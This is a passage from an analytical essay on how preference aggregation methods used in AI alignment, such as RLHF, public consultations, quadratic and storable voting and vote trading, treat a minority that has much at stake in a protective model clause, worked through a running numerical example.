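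This is because the curve is nearly straight when little is at stake, so a person with 2.5 times as much at stake moves the win rate by about 2.5 times as much. The curve flattens when a lot is at stake. At full scale, a member of N already picks P almost every time, so a stake of 100 instead of 10 would make no visible difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise find that Borda tends to give too little weight to very high and very low utilities. They add that this could be good or bad, since serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

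Noise also makes the result harder to detect. P wins 50.02 per cent of comparisons, so it would need about 18 million of them for its lead to reach twice the standard error. S, which wins 52.8 per cent at the same scale, would need only about 1,200. Noisy choices can therefore help a minority with a clear advantage in total utility, but the result for a clause like P, with gains of 300 against losses of 280, would depend largely on luck.

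Nobody knows in advance how closely raters' inconsistency reflects what they have at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that choice rates can badly misstate importance. People would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are near 100 per cent, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important and would not distinguish a rater who protects her safety from one who corrects a typo.

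Populations with very different interests can produce the same choices. At full scale, P's win rate is 31.3 per cent and its total effect is a gain of 20. If all 100 people instead lost 0.79 from P, the win rate would be the same but the total would be a loss of 79. The sum rule adopts P in the first population and rejects it in the second. No amount of data can distinguish the two populations if each comparison comes from a different anonymous person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people who always choose what they prefer, and Halpern and colleagues extend it to any choice curve that isn't a straight line.

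### How much total utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as distortion, which is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that no average utility is lost. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow a logistic curve with a parameter β, where a higher β means people more reliably choose what they prefer.

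If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, and about 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a population much like the one in the running example. A small minority needs one option and gets nothing from any other, while the majority gets a little from every option except that one. With β at 10 and a majority stake of 0.01, a minority of about 4.8 per cent makes every comparison split 50–50. The option the minority needs gives five times the average utility of any other, but the data can't be used to identify it.

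RLHF does worse than this lower limit. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with β, or has no upper limit if developers choose the two answers in each comparison together rather than independently.

The construction behind the exponential result shows that RLHF can also favour a minority for the wrong reason. Almost everyone loves option C, but the original model almost never produces it, and the penalty keeps it rare. That mostly leaves A, which the large majority likes slightly, and B, which only a tiny minority wants. Most comparisons are against C, so A and B nearly always lose. The minority gives B a few extra wins, so B gets a higher score than A, and training moves the model towards B even though A has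 far higher average utility.

Gölz and colleagues show that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit exactly. It does not use scores, and instead searches for a model whose answers would not lose on average to those of any other permitted model. The model may pick among several answers at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the same approach because it follows the majority whenever one option beats each of the others.

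This worst-case guarantee doesn't help N when choices are reliable. With no noise, the rule applied to the eight specifications adopts T alone with a probability of 57 per cent, no clauses with 40 per cent and S alone with 3 per cent, so it never adopts P. Borda, which has a worse guarantee, always adopts S. If the utilities are divided by ten and choices follow the logistic curve, both rules adopt all three clauses.

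Distortion can also be low when a minority loses a lot. If each person's worse result on P counts as 0, members of N have a utility of 10 with the clause and the others have 4 without it. The average utility is 3.0 with P and 2.8 without it. Rejecting P gives a ratio of only 1.07, although every member of N loses everything they had at stake. The measure is useful for someone who accepts the sum rule, but it is a poor guide to whether a protection will survive.

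### Averaging the values of two groups

Another approach is to estimate each person's values and then average them. Researchers proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They represented each person's values as weights on features of the outcome, such as the number or age of the people saved. The car would use the average of everyone's weights.

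Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the method with two groups whose members agree among themselves. They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so that only its direction matters, and count how often the minority wins when the groups disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of these cases than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' views move further apart. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent wins 25.8 per cent of disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles and 12.5 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

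Strategic reporting makes this much worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report an arrow that makes the average match its own true values. Feffer and colleagues look for a pure-strategy equilibrium, a pair of definite reports where neither group could do better by changing its own. Whenever one exists, the majority wins every disputed case. For a minority of 30 per cent, one exists as long as the two groups' true arrows are less than about 155 degrees apart. At wider angles, there is no such equilibrium.

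Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group's members don't have to coordinate for this to happen. They only need to know the size of each group and the direction of the current average. But the model simplifies a great deal. Real groups disagree internally, and few raters could work out the best false report. The model also leaves out strength of preference, because every arrow has length 1 and every disputed case counts the same. A minority that lost on a thousand trivial cases but won on P would therefore look badly treated.

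They consider two replacements. Taking the median of each weight removes the reason to lie in their two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and using that person's values also gives people no reason to lie, and it gives the minority its proportional share on average. For P, this would mean a 30 per cent chance of protection and a 70 per cent chance of none.

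### Collecting strength and protecting groups

Whitfill and Slocum tried to obtain the missing information by asking five labellers to compare pairs of answers from chatbot conversations and state how much they would pay to get the better one. The dataset contains more than 25,000 of these judgements. The labellers said that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer.

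In one test, labellers considered two models that gave different answers to three prompts. Training on the stated amounts selected the model the labeller preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for a standard method that used only the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 92 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the standard method. In a fuller training run, training on the amounts helped the model with substance, while the standard method did better on style.

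This is good evidence that a person can say which improvements matter most to them. It is much weaker evidence for comparing strength of preference between people. Nobody had to pay the amounts they gave, and Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, a form of the equal-variance scaling under which P failed by 38.4 to 43.1. They also say they aim to serve a single preference, the developer's, rather than combine different people's preferences.

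Other methods extract more information from ordinary choices. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, can reveal which types of people make up the population, under certain assumptions about the structure of their preferences. Asking raters to pick the best of three options can do something similar. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

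A reward model can also record disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. They tested these models on data that mixed comparisons of which answer was more helpful with comparisons of which was less harmful, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on harmless questions fell from 68 per cent to 66. For P, a wide range would alert developers that raters disagree, but it would not show how much N's members stand to lose, because the choices behind it look the same whether the loss is 10 or 100.

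Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to hold at once for every group on a list drawn up in advance, even if the groups overlap. The trained model can give different answers to people in different groups. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

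Personalized answers work better for coffee than for P. Members of N need the AI to refuse when other people ask about them, so giving only N's members a more protective assistant would still leave them exposed. The method also requires information about who belongs to which group, both in training and in use, and a record of who belongs to N could create the danger that P is meant to prevent.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) does consider decisions that affect everyone. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, developers can choose the model with the highest total utility among those that keep the harm to any person or group below a set limit. This requires knowing how much each person stands to lose. The paper also describes a family of rules under which nobody gains by lying.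 To stop people from exaggerating, these rules use only the direction of each person's preference on each question, not its strength. With a simple majority on each question, P again loses by 30 to 70.

### Public consultations on written rules

In public consultations, people give their views on principles instead of individual answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consulted about 1,000 US adults in 2023. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes each. They could agree, disagree or pass, and the votes did not record how much anyone cared.

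Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and it found two groups in this consultation. The organisers then selected statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. The measure calculates (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2) for each group and multiplies the results, so a statement needs support in every group to score well.

In the running example, suppose everyone votes on P and the platform puts N in one group and the other 70 people in another. N's share is 31/32 and the other group's is 1/72, so P scores about 0.01. A clause that everyone supports would score 0.96. An opposite clause, requiring the AI to help identify members of N, would score only 0.03, because N's 30 members reject it.

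A clause therefore needs support from both groups, so either group can block it. This gives a minority that wants to stop something more power than majority rule would. It does much less for a minority that needs a protection, because if neither clause is adopted, the model's behaviour depends on its other principles and the rest of its training. N's veto also depends on how the platform sorts people into groups. If it put all 100 people in one group, the clause requiring help would score 0.70 and P only 0.30. With two groups among about 1,000 people, a small minority is unlikely to have a group to itself.

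In its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI left contested matters to internal review. In the CoVal dataset, a participant's ranking can show that they prefer a refusal but not how much depends on it, though they can explain in a written reason that someone's safety is at stake. No published formula turned those reasons into weights. A reviewer could recognise that something matters more to a minority than to everyone else, but the minority would have no claim to it if the reviewer disagreed.

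Only the Inclusive.AI experiment let participants show in their votes how strongly they preferred an option. Tanusree Sharma and colleagues (2024) asked 114 US internet users to discuss and vote on how an AI system should describe politically sensitive videos. Some participants used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option uses more voting credits than the last, while others used weighted ranking to divide their votes among the options. Voting power was equal in some groups, and in others 20 per cent of the participants held 80 per cent of it.

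Participants who used quadratic voting rated the process higher on political equality and on measures of liberal democracy. Those ratings are useful evidence about whether people would accept such a vote, but they don't show that minorities with more at stake got better results. The distribution of voting power could easily matter more than the voting method. If 20 of the 100 people in the running example held 80 per cent of the votes, N's share would range from 7.5 per cent, if none of those 20 belonged to N, to 82.5 per cent, if all of them did.

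## Voting with a budget of votes

A rater who picks one of two answers, or a voter who says yes or no to a clause, can't show how much the choice matters to them. With a fixed budget of votes, people can show this by putting more votes on the clauses they care about most, which leaves fewer for the rest. Nobody else has to judge how strongly they feel.

### Storable votes

Casella (2002), in *Storable Votes*, studied the simplest kind of budget. A committee that decides one question a month would normally give each member one vote on each question. With storable votes, members can save a vote for a later question that matters more to them. The idea also works when all the questions are on one ballot. In the most studied version, each person has a regular vote on every question, plus bonus votes to spread freely across the questions. In the simplest case, each person has one bonus vote.

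In the running example, the members of M1 and M2 would add their bonus votes to T, and the members of N would add theirs to S. P would lose by 30 to 70 and S by 60 to 70. When a bonus vote counts the same as a regular one, a united minority can win only if it is more than a third of the voters, and N is only 30 per cent. If a bonus vote counted as one and a half regular votes, S would pass by 75 to 70. If it counted as three, half of N's members could use theirs on P and half on S, and both clauses would pass by 75 to 70, as long as everyone else's bonus votes stayed on T. By choosing the weight of a bonus vote, the designers therefore decide how large a minority has to be to win.

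Casella and Sanchez summarise the theoretical case for the bonus vote. Suppose nobody knows in advance which side of a question will be larger, and supporters feel as strongly on average as opponents. Take the voters' expected gain over deciding by coin toss, and divide it by the same gain under majority voting. The result is

(K × m + b × h) / (m × (K + b)),

where K is the number of questions, b is the weight of the bonus vote, m is a voter's average strength of preference, and h is the average strength on whichever question matters most to each voter. Since h is larger than m, the ratio is always above 1. With four questions, a bonus weight of 1 and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 1.12, a 12 per cent improvement. The members of N fit neither assumption, because they can expect to be outnumbered every time and they feel more strongly than their opponents.

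### Why the cost is squared

If votes cost one credit each, a voter who thinks every vote is equally likely to matter should spend her whole budget on the question she cares about most. A member of N would spend everything on S and nothing on P, although she values P almost as much. Quadratic voting makes each additional vote on the same question more expensive. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so 100 credits buy at most ten votes on one question.

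The reason for choosing the square is easiest to see when people pay for votes with money. Suppose a voter gains u, measured in money, if a question goes her way, and believes that each extra vote raises the chance of this by the same small amount q. Buying v votes brings an expected benefit of q × u × v and costs v². One more vote adds qu to the benefit and about 2v to the cost, so she stops buying when

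v = qu / 2.

A voter with 2.5 times as much at stake buys 2.5 times as many votes. If q is the same for everyone, each side's vote total is proportional to its total stake, and the side with more at stake wins.

Only a squared cost leads people to buy votes in proportion to their stakes, because it makes the price of the next vote proportional to the number already bought. If v votes cost v³, people would buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes, and P would lose by 140 to 95.

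With credits, the voter has a fixed stock to divide among several questions. She does best when the last credit she spends on each question brings the same expected benefit, which again makes her votes proportional to her stakes. The size of the budget then determines how many votes she can afford:

votes on a question = √budget × stake in that question / √(sum of her squared stakes in all the questions).

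Casella and Sanchez give this derivation. Glen Weyl, the economist who proposed quadratic voting for yes-or-no decisions, suggested it to them. The last term matters a great deal for minorities because it means that a person's votes on P reflect how P compares with her other concerns.

### What the efficiency theorem requires

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, replaced the informal argument with a proof. They measure inefficiency as the expected loss of total utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that it approaches 0 as the number of voters grows. Their result depends on these conditions:

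- The group is choosing between two options, and people pay for votes with money that is worth the same to everyone.
- Each person's stake is private, and is an independent draw from a single distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is smooth and has upper and lower limits.
- Everyone votes to get the best result for themselves, given how the others vote, and people with equal stakes buy equal numbers of votes.
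- Close to a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other instead of jumping.

Lalley and Weyl also show that the informal argument wrongly assumes that, in equilibrium, an extra vote is equally likely to matter for everyone. If the average stake is zero, people still buy votes almost in proportion to their stakes. If the average favours one side, a person with an extreme stake on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. The theorem still holds because such people are rare, and the probability that the electorate contains one is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

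The running example is far from meeting these conditions. It has only 100 people, their preferences come in blocs, and they are voting on three clauses at once. The example also falls outside the theorem because voters use credits rather than money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that the original proposal concerned yes-or-no decisions and real money. Casella and Sanchez found no equilibrium analysis of the credit version with several questions. They assume voters believe that an extra vote always has the same effect, which may describe ordinary people reasonably well even if it isn't strictly correct.

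### One hundred credits each

Suppose each of the 100 people has 100 credits and spends them according to the formula. A member of M1 or M2 puts about 85 credits on T, 9 on P and 5 on S. A member of N puts 41 on P and 59 on S.

| Clause | Votes from each member of M1 and M2 | Votes from each member of N | Total for and against | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| P | 3.08 against | 6.40 for | 192 to 215 | Rejected |
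| S | 2.31 against | 7.68 for | 230 to 162 | Adopted |
| T | 9.23 (M1 for, M2 against) | 0 | 332 to 314 | Adopted |

N gets S, which it would have lost under majority voting, but it still doesn't get P. Equal-variance scaling gave the same result, and the totals here are its 38.4 and 43.1 multiplied by five. The two methods match because a person's standard deviation is half the square root in the formula when gains and losses add up across separate clauses and all eight specifications count equally. Voters with equal credits therefore do the scaling themselves when they vote.

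Because of the scaling, the votes also don't reflect how much N has at stake overall. If P were worth 100 and S 120 to each member of N, ten times as much as before, the members would cast the same votes and still lose the vote on P by 192 to 215.

N could do better by coordinating, because it wins S with 69 votes to spare. If each member cast about 7.2 votes on P and 6.9 on S, N would win P by 216 to 215 and S by 207 to 162. If each member instead cast eight votes on P and six on S, using exactly 100 credits, N would win P by 240 to 215 and S by 180 to 162, which leaves more room for error. Both plans assume that the other 70 people don't change their votes in response.

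They would have good reason to respond. M2 is about to lose on T, so most of its credits are having no effect. If N voted as in the table and each member of M2 moved 14 credits from T to S, S would fail by 233 to 230. If the majority knew how N planned to divide its votes, it could defeat both clauses by spending just over 18 credits per person on them, compared with 15 in the table. N's best protection would be to keep its plans secret.

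The result is much worse for N if T is not on the ballot. Each member of the majority then spends all their credits against the two protections, casting eight votes against P and six against S. P fails by 560 to 192 and S by 420 to 230. Even if N spent every credit on one clause, it would have only 300 votes, too few to pass either. But if T stayed on the ballot and the majority's stake in it were 14 instead of 12, P would pass by 192 to 188, although nobody's feelings about P had changed.

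Equal budgets therefore measure only how much a voter cares about one question relative to the others, and a minority's success depends on whether other questions divide the majority. If everyone expected T to pass easily, M1 would have no reason to spend credits on it and could use them against P and S instead.

*Voting Squared* (2015) argues that supermajority rules and rights protected by judges work badly, for example by causing gridlock or corruption, and presents quadratic voting as a better answer to the tyranny of the majority. But with equal credits, quadratic voting would be an unreliable replacement for those protections, because whether N kept a safeguard against physical danger would depend on how bitterly other people disagreed about something unrelated.

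### Paying with money

The version that Lalley and Weyl analysed avoids this problem because people buy votes with money. A person doesn't have to take votes from T to vote on P, so adding or removing T doesn't affect P. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, votes are proportional to the original stakes. P then passes by 300 to 280 and S by 360 to 210, as under the sum rule. If N stood to lose ten times as much, it would buy ten times as many votes.

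But if N is poorer and its members' willingness to pay is halved, P fails by 150 to 280 and S by 180 to 210. N would then have been better off with equal credits, which at least secured S. The price is also hard to defend when the clause is a matter of safety, because each member of N pays 6.25 times as much as each opponent to cast 2.5 times as many votes. The version Weyl later studied shares each person's payment equally among the others. This returns some money to poorer voters but gives them no reason to buy more votes, because the refund doesn't depend on how many they buy.

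### Tests of vote budgets

Researchers in laboratory experiments pay participants according to the outcome, so they know exactly how much each decision is worth to each person. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman used such experiments in *Minorities and Storable Votes* to study a minority that a majority can normally outvote. Their theory predicts that the minority will win only when it feels strongly and the majority feels weakly, and that total payoffs will fall a little at most and may rise. The results matched the theory on how often the minority won, how its payoffs compared with the majority's, and total payoffs. The minority still won less often than it would have under the sum rule.

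People don't need to work out the best strategy for this to happen. In an earlier experiment by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*), participants departed from the equilibrium strategy but cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. Their total payoffs were still very close to the theoretical prediction.

Real ballots are a harder test because no experimenter assigns the stakes. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) attached a survey to student election ballots at two Columbia University schools in 2006. Students ranked the contests by importance and said where they would use a bonus vote. The researchers then simulated many electorates from the answers. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it won at least one contest in 15 to 30 per cent of cases, and total welfare rose in 85 to 95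 per cent of those. When both sides felt equally strongly, the effect was smaller and more variable, but still positive on balance.

The California survey by Casella and Sanchez, discussed in the first section, also tested both kinds of budget. The usable responses came from 306 people who used a bonus vote and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person in the second group could vote on different propositions with four votes of weight 1, three of 1.2, two of 1.5, or one of 2. To encourage people to take the choice seriously, the researchers promised 250 dollars to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

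All four propositions had the same result under the vote budgets as under majority voting. The closest was the measure on reporting undocumented immigrants, which failed by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. The methods gave different results only in the simulated electorates drawn from each group. Storable votes raised the share of the possible gain over a coin toss from 71 per cent under majority voting to 85 per cent. Quadratic voting raised it from 94 to 98 per cent, in a group where majority voting had left little to improve.

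The two groups were not directly comparable, so Casella and Sanchez also combined them and simulated how people would vote under each system, using three different assumptions about their behaviour. These are the averages:

| Measure | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of the possible gain over a coin toss | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | – | 18% | 34% |
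| Share of those electorates with lower total welfare than under majority voting | – | 14% | 13% |

These results are encouraging, but the differences in the first row were not statistically significant. In the simulations that used people's actual choices, when a minority won, total welfare was lower than under majority voting in 28 per cent of electorates with storable votes and 36 per cent with quadratic voting. One reason was that 40 per cent of the quadratic voters chose the single heavy vote, when theory recommended it for only 24 per cent. Averaged over all the assumptions about behaviour, giving everyone an additional regular vote on each proposition cut minority victories under quadratic voting from 30 to 19 per cent of electorates, and the share of those victories that lowered welfare from 31 to 18 per cent.

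The California study is limited evidence for a group like N. Its minorities were whoever happened to be on the smaller side of a proposition, and its 100-point scale could not show differences in how much people had at stake overall.

The Democratic caucus of the Colorado House of Representatives also used quadratic voting, in April 2019, to choose priorities from 107 possible bills. Each member had 100 tokens. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes, and nobody spent all their tokens on one bill. This suggests that legislators can use the system sensibly, and participants' favourable ratings in the Inclusive.AI experiment suggest the same of the public. But choosing priorities is less contentious than deciding whether a minority keeps a protection.

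### Collusion

Because the cost is squared, people get more votes by spreading their credits across clauses, and groups can exploit this by coordinating. Suppose one person cares only about P and another only about S. Acting alone, each can spend 100 credits to cast ten votes for their own clause. If they both split their credits evenly between the two clauses, each person casts 7.07 votes for P and 7.07 for S, so both clauses get 14.1 votes. This resembles a direct exchange of votes, except that the squared cost also creates extra votes.

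When people pay with money, a group can also buy more votes in total. If each of its M members counts the benefit of her votes to the whole group, the group buys M times as many votes for the same stakes. Using California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage as an example, Weyl (2015) estimated in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* that three to seven colluders might be enough to do serious damage if they held the most extreme views on one side, they colluded perfectly, and nobody else expected it.

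Weyl replies that members of such a group would be tempted to cheat, because each could save money by buying fewer votes and leaving the rest to the others. He estimates that when one side has a clear lead in total stakes, the group would need nearly 100 members before none of them wanted to drop out, and a group that large would be hard to hide from the authorities. These numbers come from approximations, and Weyl says he is at least 90 per cent confident in the results he calls "claims". His reply is much stronger for a state that can prosecute vote buyers than for a company running an online panel.

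Selling votes is a related danger. *Quadratic Payments: A Primer*, by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, warns that if people can sell their votes, the system becomes one dollar, one vote. The remedy is a ballot so private that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. A participant in the online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion*, which quotes this warning, argues that open coalitions are different. The Teamsters union's alliance with the American civil rights movement was public and legal, and it deceived nobody. By that standard, N's members could openly agree to cast eight votes on P and six on S.

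N has its own reason to want a private ballot. A person who spends 41 credits on P, 59 on S and none on T almost certainly belongs to N, so leaked ballots would reveal the information that P is supposed to protect.

### Fake identities

Each extra vote under one name uses more of a voter's budget than the last, so someone who votes under several names can get more votes from the same total. Spending 100 dollars under one name buys ten votes, but splitting it evenly across four names buys 20. With credits, each fake account also brings a new budget. Three fake accounts that spent all their credits on P would turn its defeat into a win by 222 to 215, and seven that spent theirs against S would defeat it by 232 to 230. Under majority voting, N would need 41 fake accounts to pass P.

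Weyl replies that fraud would have to be extremely ambitious to change the result in a large population. That is less reassuring for a panel of about 1,000 people, the size of the consultations that Anthropic and OpenAI have held, so an organiser would have to verify that each account belonged to a different real person. The organiser could do this without recording who belongs to N by keeping the identity check separate from the ballots.

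### Control of the agenda

Removing T is the simplest way for an organiser to defeat N, but adding questions can also work. Suppose the ballot includes three more clauses, each of which would leave every member of N 10 units worse off and everyone else 1 unit better off. N defeats all three by 129 to 53, but doing so uses up credits it needed for S, which now fails by 154 to 160.

Casella later tested one form of agenda control in the laboratory by letting one participant choose the order of the proposals. Storable votes performed as well compared with majority voting as they had before. This result helps address worries about the order of proposals, but the participant could not add new ones.

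Giving each clause its own budget would stop people from using decoys to drain other voters' credits. But everyone would then spend the full amount on every clause they cared about, and P would lose 30 to 70, as in an ordinary vote. An organiser could instead fix the list of questions before anyone knew who stood to gain, but this is difficult when the groups and their interests are already familiar. Paying with money removes the problem for voters who can afford it. If the members of N can't afford it, they have an interest in adding ballot questions that set M1 and M2 against each other.

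## Trading votes between issues

A vote budget lets each person move votes from one clause to another. In vote trading, or logrolling, people exchange votes with each other. One side votes against its preference on one question in return for votes on another. N is well placed to trade because it has 30 votes on Clause T and doesn't care whether T passes, while the other 70 people are almost evenly split over it.

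### What N has to sell

The classic defence of vote trading is James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argue that someone who passionately opposes a measure and someone who slightly favours it could both be better off if the opponent could offer the supporter something in exchange for their vote. Their example is a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. They thought it might pass in a national referendum but had no chance in Congress, where the minority's supporters would promise votes on other measures to defeat it. Vote trading protects any minority with useful votes to offer, even one that endangers another minority, as many Southern Democrats did in 1962 by defending racial segregation.

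In the running example, M2 can offer to vote for P and S if N votes against T. P and S then pass by 64 to 36, and T fails by the same margin. Each member of M2 gains 12 from T's defeat and loses 7 on P and S, ending at −7 instead of −12. Each member of N goes from 0 to +22. The trade hurts M1, whose members each drop from +12 to −7, but the total for all 100 people still rises from 24 to 170, not far below the 194 that the sum rule achieves.

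N can make this deal only because its votes can change the result on T. If M1 had 51 members and M2 only 19, T would pass by 51 to 49 even with all of N against it, and M2 would have no reason to make an offer. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, observe that a voter who loses on every issue has no valuable vote to trade. The minority that most needs protection, one that a solid majority opposes on everything, is in this position.

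### Why the deal doesn't last

M1 has lost T and received nothing in return, so it has good reason to make counteroffers. The table starts with the deal between M2 and N. Everyone in the groups named in the last column of each row would prefer the next row, and those named in the last row would prefer the first.

| Clauses adopted | Each member of M1 | Each member of M2 | Each member of N | Who prefers the next package |
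|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| P and S | −7 | −7 | +22 | M1 and M2 (70 votes) |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | M1 and N (66 votes) |
| P, S and T | +5 | −19 | +22 | M1 and M2 (70 votes) |
| T | +12 | −12 | 0 | M2 and N (64 votes) |

M1 and M2 first agree to drop P and S and leave T rejected. M1 then does better by joining N to adopt all three clauses. M1 and M2 can then both gain by keeping only T, which is the result of ordinary majority voting. From there, M2 can repeat its original offer to N.

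Buchanan and Tullock describe similar instability in a township of 100 farmers who vote on repairs to local roads. Each road serves only four or five farmers, so every repair fails if the farmers vote on each one separately. A coalition of 51 could repair its own roads partly at the others' expense, but the 49 outsiders need to attract only two of its members to form a new majority. Tullock still claimed, in an appendix to their book, that cyclical majorities would vanish if vote trading were the norm.

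Later work showed that he had it backwards. Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, proved for two yes-or-no issues that if a majority can gain by trading votes, there must be a cycle. Joseph Kadane and Joe Oppenheimer had reached much the same result in 1972, as had R. E. Park in 1967. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* (1975) gives a short proof for any number of issues. The proof starts with the package that follows the majority on every issue. Any other package decides at least one issue against the majority, so a majority would prefer the same package with that issue reversed. The first package is therefore the only one that could be unbeaten. If a majority prefers a package it can reach by trading votes, the first package is beaten too, so every package loses to some other. Because the number of packages is finite, repeatedly moving to a package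 that beats the current one must eventually lead back to an earlier one.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The group decides by simple majority.
- A person's preference on one clause doesn't depend on what happens to the others.
- Nobody is indifferent between two packages.
- The number of voters is odd.

The last two conditions rule out ties. The running example meets neither, since N is indifferent to T and there are 100 people, but each of the eight possible packages still loses to another by at least 64 to 36.

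The theorem also requires a majority to prefer the trade. In a group of five, two people might gain by swapping votes while the other three would prefer the original result. Miller's later overview, *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), shows that such trades can occur without a cycle, as long as the other three don't respond. Koehler had claimed in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that vote trading and cycles occur under the same conditions. This holds for three voters, where any two traders are a majority, but not for larger groups.

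Much of this literature treats cycles as a defect, but N might reasonably see them differently, because the only package that could be unbeaten is the one that majority voting produces, and N gets nothing from it. A cycle at least gives N repeated chances to join the winning side. That may be enough for S, since a service that comes and goes is still useful some of the time. It helps much less with P, because once the AI has helped someone identify members of N, restoring the clause doesn't undo the harm.

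### Promises and ballots

How long a deal lasts also depends on what people exchange. If they exchange promises, anyone can break theirs, and a secret ballot hides who did. Buchanan and Tullock give this as one reason to expect little trading in referendums, and it would apply equally to an online panel with private ballots.

The order of voting matters too. If the group votes on T first, N has to vote as promised before it gets anything in return, and M2 can then save 7 units per person by voting against P and S. If P and S come first, N can easily keep its side of the bargain, because it loses nothing by voting against T. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which people voted on issues in sequence and could return favours. Cooperation was only partial, and early issues passed more often than late ones. People who expect to deal with each other again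 have a stronger reason to keep their promises, because breaking one may lose them future support.

Members would not need to trust each other if they exchanged the ballots themselves. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2021) models a committee in which any two members can swap votes whenever both gain immediately. For both to gain, each must give up a vote that decides an issue, and that issue must matter less to them than the one on which they receive a vote. Members can make only a limited number of such swaps, so trading always stops at a stable allocation, where no pair can gain from another swap.

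Under these rules, trading would never start in the running example, because P and S each lose by 40 votes and no single vote can change either result. N and M2 would have to trade as groups. Suppose 21 members of M2 give N their votes on P and S, and three members of N give M2 their votes on T. P and S then pass by 51 to 49, and T fails by 37 to 36 with the rest of N abstaining. M1 and M2 can no longer agree to drop P and S, because N holds a majority of the votes on both. M1 can't trade for N's remaining votes on T, because N already has everything it wants.

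This deal is stable even though the majority's preferences still form a cycle. But it lasts only until the next vote, when everyone again has one vote on each clause. Companies regularly revise the rules for their models, so N would have to trade votes for P again each time.

Larger groups don't always reach such a stable point. Casella and Macé report that when coalitions of any size can trade, some sequences of trades go on forever, although there is always at least one that ends. It ends at an outcome for which no alternative would be better for everyone. Even in a version of the theory where people consider the whole chain of future trades, there may be no path to a stable allocation.

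Casella and Palfrey tested the simpler theory in the laboratory. More than two thirds of the vote allocations at which trading ended were stable. On average, participants gained or gave up votes on each proposal as the theory predicted for their roles. The theory predicted individual trades less well, and the 2017 version of their paper reports only weak support for those predictions. Many trades involved votes that made no difference to the result. Participants tended to collect votes on the proposals that mattered most to them anyway, perhaps as a precaution. This is encouraging evidence that people trade towards what they care about. The experiment didn't test whether a large minority can organise a trade involving dozens of people, as N would need to.

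### The cheaper concession

M2 doesn't have to offer both protections. Each member of M2 loses 3 units under S and 4 under P, while each member of N gains 12 under S and 10 under P. If M2 offers only one protection, it will therefore offer S, which hurts its own members less and helps N more. With S adopted and the other two clauses rejected, each member of M2 ends at −3 instead of −7, and each member of N is still 12 units better off than with no deal.

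If people exchange ballots, the number of votes N trades away determines whether it can still get P. Suppose N gives M2 only three votes on T in return for S. N can then give M1 two more votes on T in return for enough votes to pass P. T now passes by 38 to 37, N has both protections, and the outcome is the same as under the sum rule. Each member of M2 ends at −19, worse off than if they had never traded.

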